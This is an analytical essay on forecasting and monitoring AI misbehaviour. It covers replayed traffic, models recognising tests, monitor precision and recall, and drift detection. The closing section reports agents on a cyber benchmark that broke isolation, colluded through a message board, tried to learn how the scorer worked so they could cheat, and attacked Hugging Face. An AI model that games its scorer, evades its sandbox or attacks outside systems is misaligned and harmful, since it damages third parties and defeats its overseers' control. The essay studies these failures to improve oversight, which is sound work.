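Traffic also changes while a single model is in service. For the median category, the misbehaviour rate varied more within one model's deployment than between successive models, although changes to the system prompt (OpenAI's standing instructions to the model) may explain some of this. The researchers conclude that prefixes should probably come from the most recent weeks. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI replayed conversations broadly representative of recent GPT-5.4 traffic.

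### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

OpenAI reports that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, has already affected the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues measured it in GPT-5.2 on real conversations, replayed conversations and traditional tests, including coding tasks, a mathematics exam and scenarios designed to provoke scheming.

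In one measurement, a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read whole trajectories and judged whether each came from a test. It classified 98.9% to 100% of trajectories in each traditional group as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones. It seemed to rely largely on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

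These figures show that the cues are present but don't show whether the model notices them while it works. The other two measurements were taken by searching its chain of thought for signs that it does. GPT-5.2 explicitly reasoned that it was in an alignment test in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment-test runs. It reasoned about how someone would grade or oversee its work, which the researchers call metagaming, in 0.12% of real conversations and 62% to 76% of alignment-test runs. On all three measures, the rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones. A monitor also judged that such reasoning affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in replayed conversations.

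This is a second reason not to treat a stress-test rate as a live rate. The test gives no information about the weights $w_i$, and it may also get the failure rate $f_i$ wrong. If the runs in the invented stress test looked like tests, its 20% is a rate for recognisable tests, and the rate in the same situation at work could be higher or lower. A model that suspects it is under supervision might behave better, while one that thinks about its score might cut more corners, so no fixed multiplier can correct the rate.

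A tester can at least measure how well stress-test runs can be told apart from real ones by giving a detector a mixture of both. If the detector separates them almost perfectly, she should not use the stress-test rate to estimate $f_i$ in live traffic, although the failures she found still show what the agent can do.

OpenAI chose the Challenging Prompts because earlier models had failed on them, and this is the more likely cause of their weak forecasts. Evaluation awareness probably does not explain the weakness, because the prompts come from real conversations and OpenAI notes that its tests built on real traffic do not have that problem.

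Similar awareness rates also don't prove that the replay is realistic in every way. In a forum discussion of the work by Williams and colleagues, one commenter says that tool errors and other surprises, such as a file that changed since the model last read it, make models suspect a test in both real and simulated runs. The commenter thinks this is why awareness is slightly lower in replay without simulated tools. If so, the lower rate means that the replay lacks some of the faults of ordinary use.

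The problem has grown with newer models. Transformer, a news site, reports that GPT-6 Astra expressed much more evaluation awareness than GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the true rate may be higher still because Astra puts less of its reasoning into words. Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access, concluded that this seriously limited the value of its tests.

### Simulating an agent's tools

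Replaying a chat mostly requires text, but replaying an agent's work also requires its tools. The files and services those tools depend on may have changed since the original run. An unreleased model with access to the live systems could also leak data or damage something during the test.

Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the results of the agent's tool calls. They tested this on about 120,000 trajectories from OpenAI employees' use of Codex, all from cases where they had the full state of the code.

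The stand-in can read the original trajectory, so it can return the same result for an identical call, even if that result was a temporary failure. It has a copy of the code from the time of the run, in a container where it can run commands that don't need a network. It can also search a database of past tool calls and results, and it has read-only access to network services.

A discriminator based on GPT-5.4 measured realism by comparing two continuations of the same trajectory, one real and one simulated, and labelling one of them as real. It chose the simulated run in 11.6% of comparisons at first and in 49.5% with all four aids, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid seemed to help on its own, and the benefits added up.

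The 49.5% applies only to this discriminator, though. The researchers tuned the prompts for both the stand-in and the discriminator over eight rounds. An engineer who knew the code might also notice mistakes that the discriminator missed. The original trajectory is less useful when the new agent takes a very different path, which may be how a new kind of misbehaviour begins.

For forecasting, it matters more whether the simulation gives the right rates. When the researchers replayed GPT-5.4 on its own Codex traffic, its misalignment rates were close to the real ones, and OpenAI says they were "just about" within the error bars. Using the same method, the researchers predicted that GPT-5.5 would be worse in most categories. The paper does not report GPT-5.5's live rates, so this agent forecast can't yet be checked against them, as the chat forecasts were.

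OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for higher-severity misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks. According to the card, evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can establish. Astra's chain of thought is also less revealing than Sol's, so if the graders relied on it, some of the drop in flags could be because Astra's misbehaviour was harder to detect.

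### Replaying public conversations

Outside evaluators cannot see OpenAI's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its contributors received free access to older ChatGPT models and agreed to have their chats released. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, the average forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private traffic. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of cases, slightly better than chance.

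The graders could still read the chain of thought, which outsiders usually cannot. Without it, the average error in the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) included more models and found a similar rise, from 3.6 to 4.0. The error rose most for concealed uncertainty, where it roughly tripled. This makes sense because a confident answer may look the same whether or not the model was uncertain.

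WildChat is least useful for forecasting agents' misbehaviour. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. In the six categories most closely linked to agents' work, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 across all the misalignment categories, so the two figures presumably use different kinds of average. Still, errors are clearly larger in those six categories, which matters for monitoring agents because they include lying about tools and misrepresenting completed work.

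Public conversations allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply contained any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that invents long conversations to provoke serious misalignment. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

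This agreement is surprising because one method uses ordinary chats and the other uses extreme scenarios. The WildChat results may reflect a general tendency that extends to serious misconduct, or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults such as hallucination and excessive compliance. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. They also acknowledge that the judge, an OpenAI model, may favour other OpenAI models. Using the older model o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

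### Simulated users

Deployment simulation regenerates only one reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, and the user never responds to the new one. In preliminary chat experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating more turns. But some failures take several turns to appear. For example, an agent may contradict an earlier promise, or ask again for an order number the customer has already given.

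Replaying the customer's original messages wouldn't solve this, because they may no longer make sense if the new agent has asked a different question. In the Meta paper *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents*, Luo and Gao (2026) give the example of a customer whose next recorded message is "yes" or "that one".

Luo and Gao instead use a language model to play the customer. The model works from the intentions and answers in the original conversation, and must express every intention without adding a new one. It raises its requests one at a time and answers a question only if the original customer supplied the answer or a separate profile contains it. It sees only what the agent would show a customer, so it can't react to hidden instructions or reasoning. Luo and Gao also simulate customers from written instructions, which can represent spam, unusual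 requests or attempted attacks that past traffic may not contain.

A simulated customer can create false results. If it doesn't ask for a refund that the real customer wanted, the agent may appear to have solved the whole problem. If it gives the order number too early, nobody can tell whether the agent would have asked for it. Luo and Gao therefore require checks of the simulator before anyone uses it to judge an agent. The simulator must preserve the customer's intentions and manner, write comprehensible messages, and give stable results when the agent has not changed. A simulated conversation that changes the task is invalid, even if people find it more natural than an exact replay.

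Luo and Gao say their evidence does not establish that simulated customers are equivalent to real people. Their two production studies examine automated judges and human reviewers, and the paper publishes no scores for the simulated customers on these checks. Simulated customers are therefore a reasonable way to find failures over several turns, but nobody has shown that they can forecast how often those failures will occur.

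An operator could combine the two methods by taking test situations from the openings of real conversations, then having a simulated customer continue some of those conversations. She could first try the simulated customer on the current agent, whose live misbehaviour rates are known. If the simulated conversations do not reproduce those rates, they are unlikely to forecast the rates of the agent's successor well.

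### Rare failures, new abilities and outside checks

A replay can't reliably measure failures that are too rare for its sample size. OpenAI puts the limit in its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could deliberately include more of the situations where misbehaviour is likely, then adjust the results for how often those situations really occur, but this requires already knowing which situations they are.

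New abilities are harder to deal with, because a larger sample of old traffic would not help. If a new model can work alone for days or use a tool that its predecessor lacked, past conversations contain few requests that would exercise those abilities. This kind of gap appeared when OpenAI used its long-running model internally and the model failed in new ways that, according to OpenAI, existing pre-release tests had not captured. Stress tests remain necessary for such cases, since a tester can create a situation that no user has met yet.

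OpenAI was also assessing its own models in this study. It supplied the private traffic, chose the categories, wrote the graders and used its own models to run them. To its credit, it published its failed comparison with the naive forecast and disclosed corrections that made its method look worse. No outside group appears to have replicated the results. An independent researcher could repeat the WildChat part, but would still need OpenAI's live rates to check the forecasts.

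## Setting alert thresholds and measuring what the monitor misses

An operator can use replayed conversations to forecast roughly how many cases of misbehaviour to expect after release. She then has to decide how suspicious a trajectory must look before the monitor raises an alert, and find out how many cases the monitor misses. Both tasks are much harder when the misbehaviour is rare.

Take an invented agent that completes 10 million trajectories in 100 days. One in 100,000 contains the misbehaviour, and the monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%:

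| | True cases | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| All trajectories | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,090 alerts are true, a precision of 0.9%. On a simulated test set of 1,000 bad runs and 1,000 harmless ones, the same monitor would flag 900 of the bad runs and one of the harmless ones, a precision of 99.9%. Precision is higher only because harmless runs make up a much smaller share of the test set.

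With base rate $p$, recall $r$ and false positive rate $f$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{rp}{rp + f(1-p)}.$$

For one alert in two to be true, the two terms in the denominator must be equal, so

$$f = \frac{rp}{1-p} = \frac{0.9 \times 0.00001}{0.99999} \approx 0.000009.$$

That is 9 false alarms per million harmless trajectories, about 111 times fewer than the monitor raises now. Better recall would not make up for the current false alarm rate, because a monitor that caught all 100 cases would still have a precision of only 1%.

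Published precision figures often assume much higher base rates. *StepShield* (2026) describes a monitor with a recall of 95.4% and a false positive rate of 5.6%, and calculates that 60% of its alerts would be true "even at realistic base rates", using a rate of 8.1%. On the invented traffic, this monitor would raise about 560,000 false alerts, and one alert in 5,900 would be true. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumes a rate of 8% and requires a monitor to miss at most a quarter of cases with a precision of at least 70%. None of the models it tested met both requirements.

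A detector can also rank runs well and still give mostly false alerts. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) has an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scores a random hijacked run above a random harmless one 88% of the time. With its threshold set to catch 80% of attacks, 7.6% of its alerts were correct when 2% of runs were attacks. That share would fall to 0.4% if one run in a thousand were an attack.

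### From alerts to reviewer hours

If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each alert, the 10,090 alerts take about 1,680 hours, or more than three people working full-time over the 100 days. That is nearly 19 hours of review for each true case found. The time is well spent if the agent has been deleting customers' databases, but not if it has been apologising too often, so low precision alone is not a reason to raise the threshold.

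The alert threshold should depend on whether the least suspicious alerts are still worth reading. If catching a true case saves 100 hours of repair work, a ten-minute review is worth the time whenever the chance of a true case is above 1 in 600. This rule needs calibrated probabilities, and a monitor's raw scores are seldom calibrated.

An operator without them can start from the number of alerts her team can read and flag only that many of the highest-scoring runs. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares detectors this way on runs where an agent may claim success after failing. When each method flagged 10% of runs, a fast statistical detector found 72% of the false claims, though half of its flags were wrong, and the best language-model judge found 13%. These figures imply that about 7% of the runs contained a false claim. Flagging 10% of the hypothetical traffic would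 produce a million alerts.

The monitor's instructions also affect the balance between missed violations and false alarms. In *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), monitors asked to provide evidence missed fewer safety and permission violations, but their false alarms rose sharply. The paper suggests that monitors over-interpret text that is easy to quote.

Severity levels let reviewers spend their time unevenly. Suppose the monitor grades its alerts like this (invented figures again):

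| Severity | Alerts | True cases | Share read | Hours | True cases found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 200 | 40 | all | 33 | 40 |
| Medium | 1,890 | 35 | all | 315 | 35 |
| Low | 8,000 | 15 | 5%, at random | 67 | about 1 |
| Total | 10,090 | 90 | | 415 | about 76 |

The work falls by three quarters, and the recall of the whole process falls from 90% to about 76%. An operator who still quotes 90% is reporting the recall of the monitor alone, which overstates the share of cases that anyone learns about.

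She could instead send every alert to a slower, more careful model. If that model keeps 95% of the true alerts and dismisses 95% of the false ones, reviewers receive about 86 true alerts and 500 false ones, which take 98 hours to review. Precision rises to about 15%, and the combined recall is 86%.

The second model's error rates must be measured on trajectories that the first monitor flagged. The harmless runs among these are the ones that look most like misbehaviour, so a model that dismisses 95% of ordinary harmless runs may dismiss far fewer of them. At an attack rate of 2%, the detector of hijacked agents had a precision of 11.7% when its harmless runs were all ordinary and 3.9% when they were all difficult. If the second model dismissed only 80% of the false alerts, the review would take about 350 hours instead of 98.

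### Estimating the base rate from flagged counts

An operator might hope to skip the reading and work out the base rate from the number of flags. The expected flagged share is $y = f + (r-f)p$, which rearranges to

$$\hat{p} = \frac{y - f}{r - f}.$$

Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. In the example, $y$ is 0.001009, so the estimate is $0.000009/0.899$, or 1 in 100,000, which is the true rate.

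It is correct only because the operator knew $f$ exactly. Suppose her estimate of $f$ is off by 1% of its value:

| Assumed false positive rate | Estimated cases per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.099% | 2.1 |
| 0.100% | 1.0 |
| 0.101% | −0.1 |

The true cases add only 0.0009 percentage points to the flagged share, so an error of 0.001 points in the false positive rate is larger than their entire contribution. The estimate would be unreliable even if $f$ were known exactly, because the number of alerts varies by chance with a standard deviation of about 100, and only 90 of the alerts are true.

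Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply the correction to language models that grade answers. They estimate the error rates from human-labelled examples and add a confidence interval that covers the uncertainty in those rates. To narrow the interval, they choose how to divide the labelling between correct and incorrect answers. In one of their cases, about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points. That is useful for a score near 30%, but 10 points is ten thousand times the base rate here. By their variance formula, an interval of plus or minus 1 in 100,000 would take about 47 million labelled harmless trajectories, several times the traffic the operator wants to measure.

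Luo and Gao measure a judge's quality mainly by its net detection rate, which is recall minus false positive rate. This measure identifies judges whose verdicts carry almost no information. One of their judges had been in production for more than a year when its first audit against live traffic gave a net detection rate of −0.022 for failures of the agent's own ability, slightly worse than chance. But when events are rare, a monitor can have a high net detection rate and still produce flags that are almost useless for estimating the base rate, as the invented monitor does with a score of 0.899.

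*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for spotting the problem. When a violation is rare, the relative error of the uncorrected share is roughly the false positive rate divided by the true rate. The paper applies the correction once the false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. In the example, the false positive rate is 99% of the measured share, so a different measurement would be more useful than a more careful correction.

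*Counting the Uncounted* (2026) addresses the same arithmetic problem in a search of police crash reports for mentions of pregnancy. People audit the small set of flagged reports, a model screens a large random sample of the rest, and people then check what the model found. The paper uses this procedure instead of applying the correction to the whole collection.

For the invented monitor, reading a random sample of 1,000 alerts would take 167 hours and turn up about nine true cases. Scaling up to all the alerts gives an estimated 90 true cases, and dividing by the recall gives 100 in total. The 95% range is wide, from roughly 45 to 190, but it can't go below zero. It doesn't depend on the false positive rate, only on the sample and the recall, which is harder to measure.

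### What zero cases can prove

Sometimes an operator reads $n$ trajectories chosen at random and finds nothing. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of that is $(1-p)^n$, or about $e^{-pn}$. Setting it to 5% gives $pn = -\ln 0.05 \approx 3$, so the 95% upper limit on the rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}.$$

To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 trajectories, a reviewer would have to read about 300,000 of them and find no case. Finding no case in $n$ trajectories puts an upper limit of about $3/n$ on the failure rate, which rises to $3/(rn)$ if the reviewer recognises only a fraction $r$ of cases. Ten million trajectories with no confirmed case of scheming would give a limit of 3 in 10 million if the monitor catches every case, but 3 in 100,000 if it catches only 1%.

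Williams and colleagues used a more cautious version of this limit for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance. For their sample of about 700,000 items, the simple formula gives 0.4 per 100,000. But an automated audit might miss a behaviour that occurred only once, so they assumed that it would detect any that occurred at least ten times. They also allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, the audit could rule out only new kinds that occur in at least 2.9 of every 100,000 items. The ten-occurrence threshold rests mostly on judgement, since the audit's one success, calculator hacking, was a fairly common behaviour.

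The same limit applies to false alarms. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a monitor that flagged none of 100 harmless runs. Its false positive rate could still be as high as 3.6%, using a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider than the $3/n$ rule gives. If 5% of runs were faulty, its precision could be anywhere from 55% to 100%. On the invented traffic, a false positive rate of 3.6% would mean 360,000 false alerts. For half of the alerts to be true, the rate would have to be 9 in a million. To show that a monitor had reached that rate, the operator would have to run it on about 333,000 harmless trajectories without a false alarm.

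### Estimating recall when nobody knows the true cases

Reviewing alerts does not reveal missed cases, so the most direct way to measure recall is to seed the traffic with known failures, as in the rehearsals described earlier. Simulation helps a live monitor most in this way. If the monitor catches 45 of 50 seeded cases, its recall on cases of that kind is 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%.

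Recall on seeded faults can be misleading even about those faults. Mohammadi built a simulated customer-service desk, scripted correct runs, and changed one step in each to create a known fault. One judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, received only the customer's request and the final reply. For four of the six fault types, the reply was identical to the one in the correct run, so the judge could not detect the fault. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of these faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching correct runs just as often. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, for a recall of 99% and a false positive rate of 100%.

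To correct for this, Mohammadi applies the judge to each faulty run and to the correct run it came from, then subtracts the flag rate on the correct runs from the rate on the faulty ones. The first judge scored zero on those four types. The same model scored 1, the maximum, when it was given every step and told to check each one.

Seeded failures may also differ from real ones. In a rerun, the step-checking judge caught 44 of 50 seeded cases in which the agent stopped too early. Mohammadi then had a model act as the agent for 60 episodes. A rule-based check found 13 faulty episodes, all early stops, and the judge flagged only 6 of them. In the other seven, the model looked up the order, sent a reply that read like a resolution, and stopped, a pattern the fault generator never produced. Thirteen episodes is a small sample, and the check can't detect every kind of fault, but the gap is large.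 If the invented monitor's recall on natural cases were 46% instead of 90%, its 90 true alerts would imply about 195 cases, not 100.

Wording alone can produce such a gap. Mohammadi also seeded invented promises to customers, worded in four different sentences. The judge caught one sentence all eight times and the other three once in 42 attempts. A test set containing only the sentence it always caught would have shown 100% recall.

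Operators should vary the seeds, which are planted cases with known answers, and report recall for each kind separately. Past incidents make realistic seeds, but those the monitor discovered will make its recall look higher than it is. Seeds can also test the human reviewers. Luo and Gao add them to the normal review queue without telling anyone. They also have the first reviewer judge each sampled conversation without seeing the automated verdict.

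Random audits of unflagged trajectories avoid the question of realism because the misses they find are real, but they are unlikely to find any when misses are very rare. The invented monitor misses 10 cases among nearly 10 million unflagged trajectories. Auditing 10,000 of these trajectories would take about 1,670 hours and would almost certainly find nothing. By the $3/n$ rule, the unflagged traffic could then still contain up to 3,000 cases, so recall could be anywhere from 3% to 100%.

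Reviewers are more likely to find missed cases if they read more of the trajectories that scored just below the threshold. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains why this need not bias the estimate of how many cases were missed. The model's confidence only divides the outputs into groups, and the estimate stays valid if reviewers sample at random within each group and weight the groups by size. This finds near misses with less reviewing, but it does little to find cases the monitor confidently passed. If reviewers found no missed cases in a sample of 5,000 from the 9.9 million lowest-scoring trajectories, there could still be nearly 6,000 among them.

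A second monitor can read far more than people can. Suppose it catches 80 true cases, and the first monitor had already flagged 72 of those. That suggests a recall of 72/80, or 90%, for the first monitor and a total of

$$\frac{90 \times 80}{72} = 100$$

cases. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by counting how many marked animals turn up in a second catch.

The calculation assumes that the two monitors miss different cases for unrelated reasons. If both monitors missed another 50 cases, the counts of 90, 80 and 72 would be the same and the estimate would still be 100, but the true total would be 150 and the first monitor's recall would be 60%. *Many Steps into One* (2026) notes that language models tend to make the same mistakes. When Mohammadi sampled one judge three times and took a majority vote, the vote missed 42 of the invented promises, and for 32 of those none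 of the three samples raised a flag. Two models from different companies may share fewer mistakes, but an operator should assume that they miss some of the same cases and treat the estimated recall as an upper limit.

Letting either of two monitors raise an alert would catch more cases, but it could also double the number of false alerts. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) reports the combined recall of several automated reviewers only alongside the resulting false positive rate.

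The easiest check is to compare the monitor's flags with staff reports. If staff had independently reported 20 cases and the monitor had flagged all of them, its recall for such cases would be at least 86% with 95% confidence. But people report what they notice, such as a deleted file or a strange message, and these are also the easiest cases for a monitor to detect. Users won't report a false claim that fooled them. The same limitation applies to OpenAI's finding that its monitor had flagged everything employees reported.

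### Fixed and moving thresholds

A fixed threshold makes this month's alerts comparable with last month's, as long as the agent and its traffic stay the same. A new model can make the threshold useless. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor calibrated on one small model and applied to another raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs and distinguished failures from healthy runs barely better than chance (AUROC 0.527). After recalibration on the second model, its AUROC was 0.885. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) says that anyone who uses one set of error rates for several models should have to justify it.

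A system that adapts to changing traffic can stop detecting attacks it used to catch. *STRAL* (2026) compares frozen and adaptive systems for screening computer-security alerts. In all five samples of one dataset, its adaptive system found more attacks overall than the frozen one, but it missed some that the frozen one had caught and raised more false positives. A more cautious version tested each proposed update before accepting it. On a stream of 8.45 million events, it accepted one of 511 updates and gained 1,935 detections without losing any or adding a false positive. This required 25,550 labels.

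Adaptation is most dangerous when the system learns from traffic that already contains the problem. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, monitored a classifier that blocks harmful chatbot exchanges. They point out that counting blocked exchanges can't reveal the harmful ones the classifier misses, because those are counted as safe. Their monitor uses the classifier's internal state to estimate how often it is wrong, and raises an alarm when that estimate stays high.

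The monitor caught all 100 simulated attack campaigns but also raised 14 false alarms in 90 runs without an attack. In a further experiment, campaigns ran one after another, and each repaired campaign was added to the monitor's picture of normal traffic. Two later campaigns then raised no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so the monitoring could not show whether those campaigns had done harm. Even in the successful runs, attacks typically made up 11.5% of traffic when the alarm came, which is 11,500 times the base rate in the invented example.

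### Detecting a gradual rise

A threshold for single trajectories does not show whether the overall rate is rising. One standard tool for that is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small excesses that would be unremarkable on any one day:

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - k),$$

where $x_t$ is the day's count and $k$ is set slightly above the normal level. The alarm sounds when $S_t$ passes a limit $h$.

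The invented monitor raises about 101 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of about 10. Suppose $k = 106$ and $h = 50$. If the average rises to 116, the sum grows by about 10 a day and triggers an alarm in about six days. A simple rule that triggers an alarm on any day with more than 131 alerts would take nearly two weeks on average. If the counts varied only by chance, either rule would give a false alarm less than once a year.

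However, a rise of 15 alerts a day is more likely to come from harmless traffic than from misbehaviour, which would have to become about 18 times as common to cause it. If misbehaviour doubled, it would add only 0.9 alerts a day, less than the margin of 5 built into $k$, so the sum would hardly ever build up. Running the CUSUM on confirmed cases works better. The same doubling would raise their number from 0.9 to 1.8 a day, and with $k = 1.3$ and $h = 6$ the alarm would come in about 12 days, provided reviewers keep up with the alerts.

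Even then, the cause may lie outside the agent's model. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists changes in users' prompts, the retrieval system, the tools, user feedback and refusal rules as other possible sources of drift.

Results on language models have been mixed so far. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tuned a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini and applied it unchanged to two other models. It detected 6 of 18 drifting dialogues with one and 1 of 18 with the other. The rule may have missed so many partly because it needed 40 turns before it could raise any alarm, and the first change came at turn 34. A simpler threshold rule detected 11 and 16 of the 18, but it also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 dialogues that had no drift.

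Human labels can make such tests more reliable, and cheap model labels can supplement them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines the two. In one experiment, the risk passed its allowed level at step 280. The combined method raised an alarm at about step 500, while a method without the model labels did so at 530. The combined method kept false alarms below its target of 15%, but it saved only about 30 steps and still raised the alarm about 220 steps late.

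Watching many metrics at once increases the chance of a false alarm. If 20 independent metrics each have a 5% chance of a false alarm per day, at least one will go off on 64% of days. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% among the metrics, leaving each with a 0.25% chance. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that this greatly reduced false alarms in simulated 30-day runs, but often made real drift harder to detect.

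### Adaptive multi-dimensional monitoring

One proposal from 2025 tries to combine many metrics without a separate fixed limit for each. Shukla (2025), in *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems*, calls it adaptive multi-dimensional monitoring, or AMDM. It first converts each metric to a z-score, the number of standard deviations from its recent average. It then groups the metrics into five scores: capability, robustness, safety, human interaction and economic impact. Each score $S(t)$ has a moving reference level

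$$\theta(t) = \lambda S(t) + (1-\lambda)\,\theta(t-1),$$

and an alert follows if the score is too far from it. Shukla's default for $\lambda$ is 0.25.

A second test looks at all five scores at once using the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual a combination is given how the scores normally vary together. For example, higher efficiency and lower safety might each be within their normal range but rarely occur together.

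In ten runs of simulated workflows with anomalies added, AMDM took an average of 5.6 seconds to detect an agent drifting from its goal, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed thresholds. Its average false positive rate was 0.9%, compared with 4.5% for fixed thresholds. With only one of AMDM's two tests, detection took about 10 seconds. When the threshold was set to catch 95% of anomalies, AMDM's false positive rate was 7.5%.

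The reported speeds are also inconsistent. The paper states that AMDM was 2.3 to 3.9 seconds faster than fixed thresholds across the types of anomaly, but its figures for goal drift put the two methods 6.7 seconds apart. Shukla, the sole author, also collected 8,400 events from a real workplace assistant, and two people labelled the anomalies with good agreement. But the paper gives no separate results for these events, so it offers little evidence for the "real-world evaluation" in its title.

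The first test can also miss a slow decline, because its reference level follows the score. If a score worsens by 0.1 standard deviations at every step, the formula for $\theta(t)$ keeps the gap between the score and the reference level to at most 0.3 standard deviations, however long the decline lasts. The rolling z-scores hide some of the decline before the test is applied. Shukla reports that AMDM handled gradual drift well in simulation, which may be true of faster drift.

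The joint test measures how unusual a state is, not whether it is bad, so a sudden improvement can also trigger it. Its default false alarm rate is about 1% per step, so if each of the 8,400 logged events counted as a step, it would raise about 84 false alarms in two weeks, or six a day.

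## What the multi-agent incidents of 2025 and 2026 showed about monitoring

An alert threshold is useful only if a monitor reads the traffic and someone acts on the alerts. When agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, no model was reading the agents' reasoning as they worked, and staff who had received an earlier alert had let the tests continue. Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did.

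### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks that measures whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and meant each to work alone, without direct internet access. About 1,200 found a way to leave messages for one another through an internal service that supplied software packages. Between July 8 and July 13 they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. These figures come from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

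Most of the trouble began with tasks that may have been impossible. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI describes them as searching for solutions online, but METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, but OpenAI had never implemented that check.

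The attack followed several warnings:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and some disallowed internet access | None reported |
| June 27 | A security tool detected network scanning in the research environment | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and an improvised message board; on-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
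| July 5 | An alert followed the collapse of the package service under the agents' traffic | Staff took the service offline, rebuilt it and restricted access; cyber tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool detected unusual account activity | Staff stopped the tests and, the next day, found the link to Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. The June 27 alert was one it failed to act on. The monitoring tool worked, and the responders correctly identified what the agents were doing. They did not treat it as a reason to stop, and a more sensitive detector would not have changed that decision.

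Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, about two days after the attack began. It disclosed the intrusion on July 16 without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that by then Hugging Face had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not tell which model had produced them.

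On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. It traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, when responders investigating the previous day's alert found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. OpenAI made the discovery nine days after the attack began and 23 days after the first alert in which responders had identified the message board.

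### What was switched off and what was missed

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, writes in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that OpenAI "intentionally disabled monitoring systems" during these evaluations. OpenAI's own account supports the narrower claim that it deliberately ran the tests without the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests, to measure the most the models could do. The agents also ran without Codex's auto-review. Chain-of-thought monitoring was absent because it did not yet cover this kind of research work. Security monitoring of the network and accounts was on, and it produced the alerts.

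Those alerts came from side effects such as network scanning, a crashed service and strange account activity. None came from reading what the agents wrote, although that would have revealed much more. METR found that agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating.

Even a modest random review would probably have found the message board. METR counted 533 agents that had been on it for at least four hours before the attack started. If 40,000 agents had run by then (an invented figure, since METR says only "tens of thousands"), those 533 would be 1.3% of the total. By the $3/n$ rule, a random sample of about 225 trajectories would have had a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so a model would have had to do most of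 the reading, but it would not have needed to detect cases as rare as one in 100,000.

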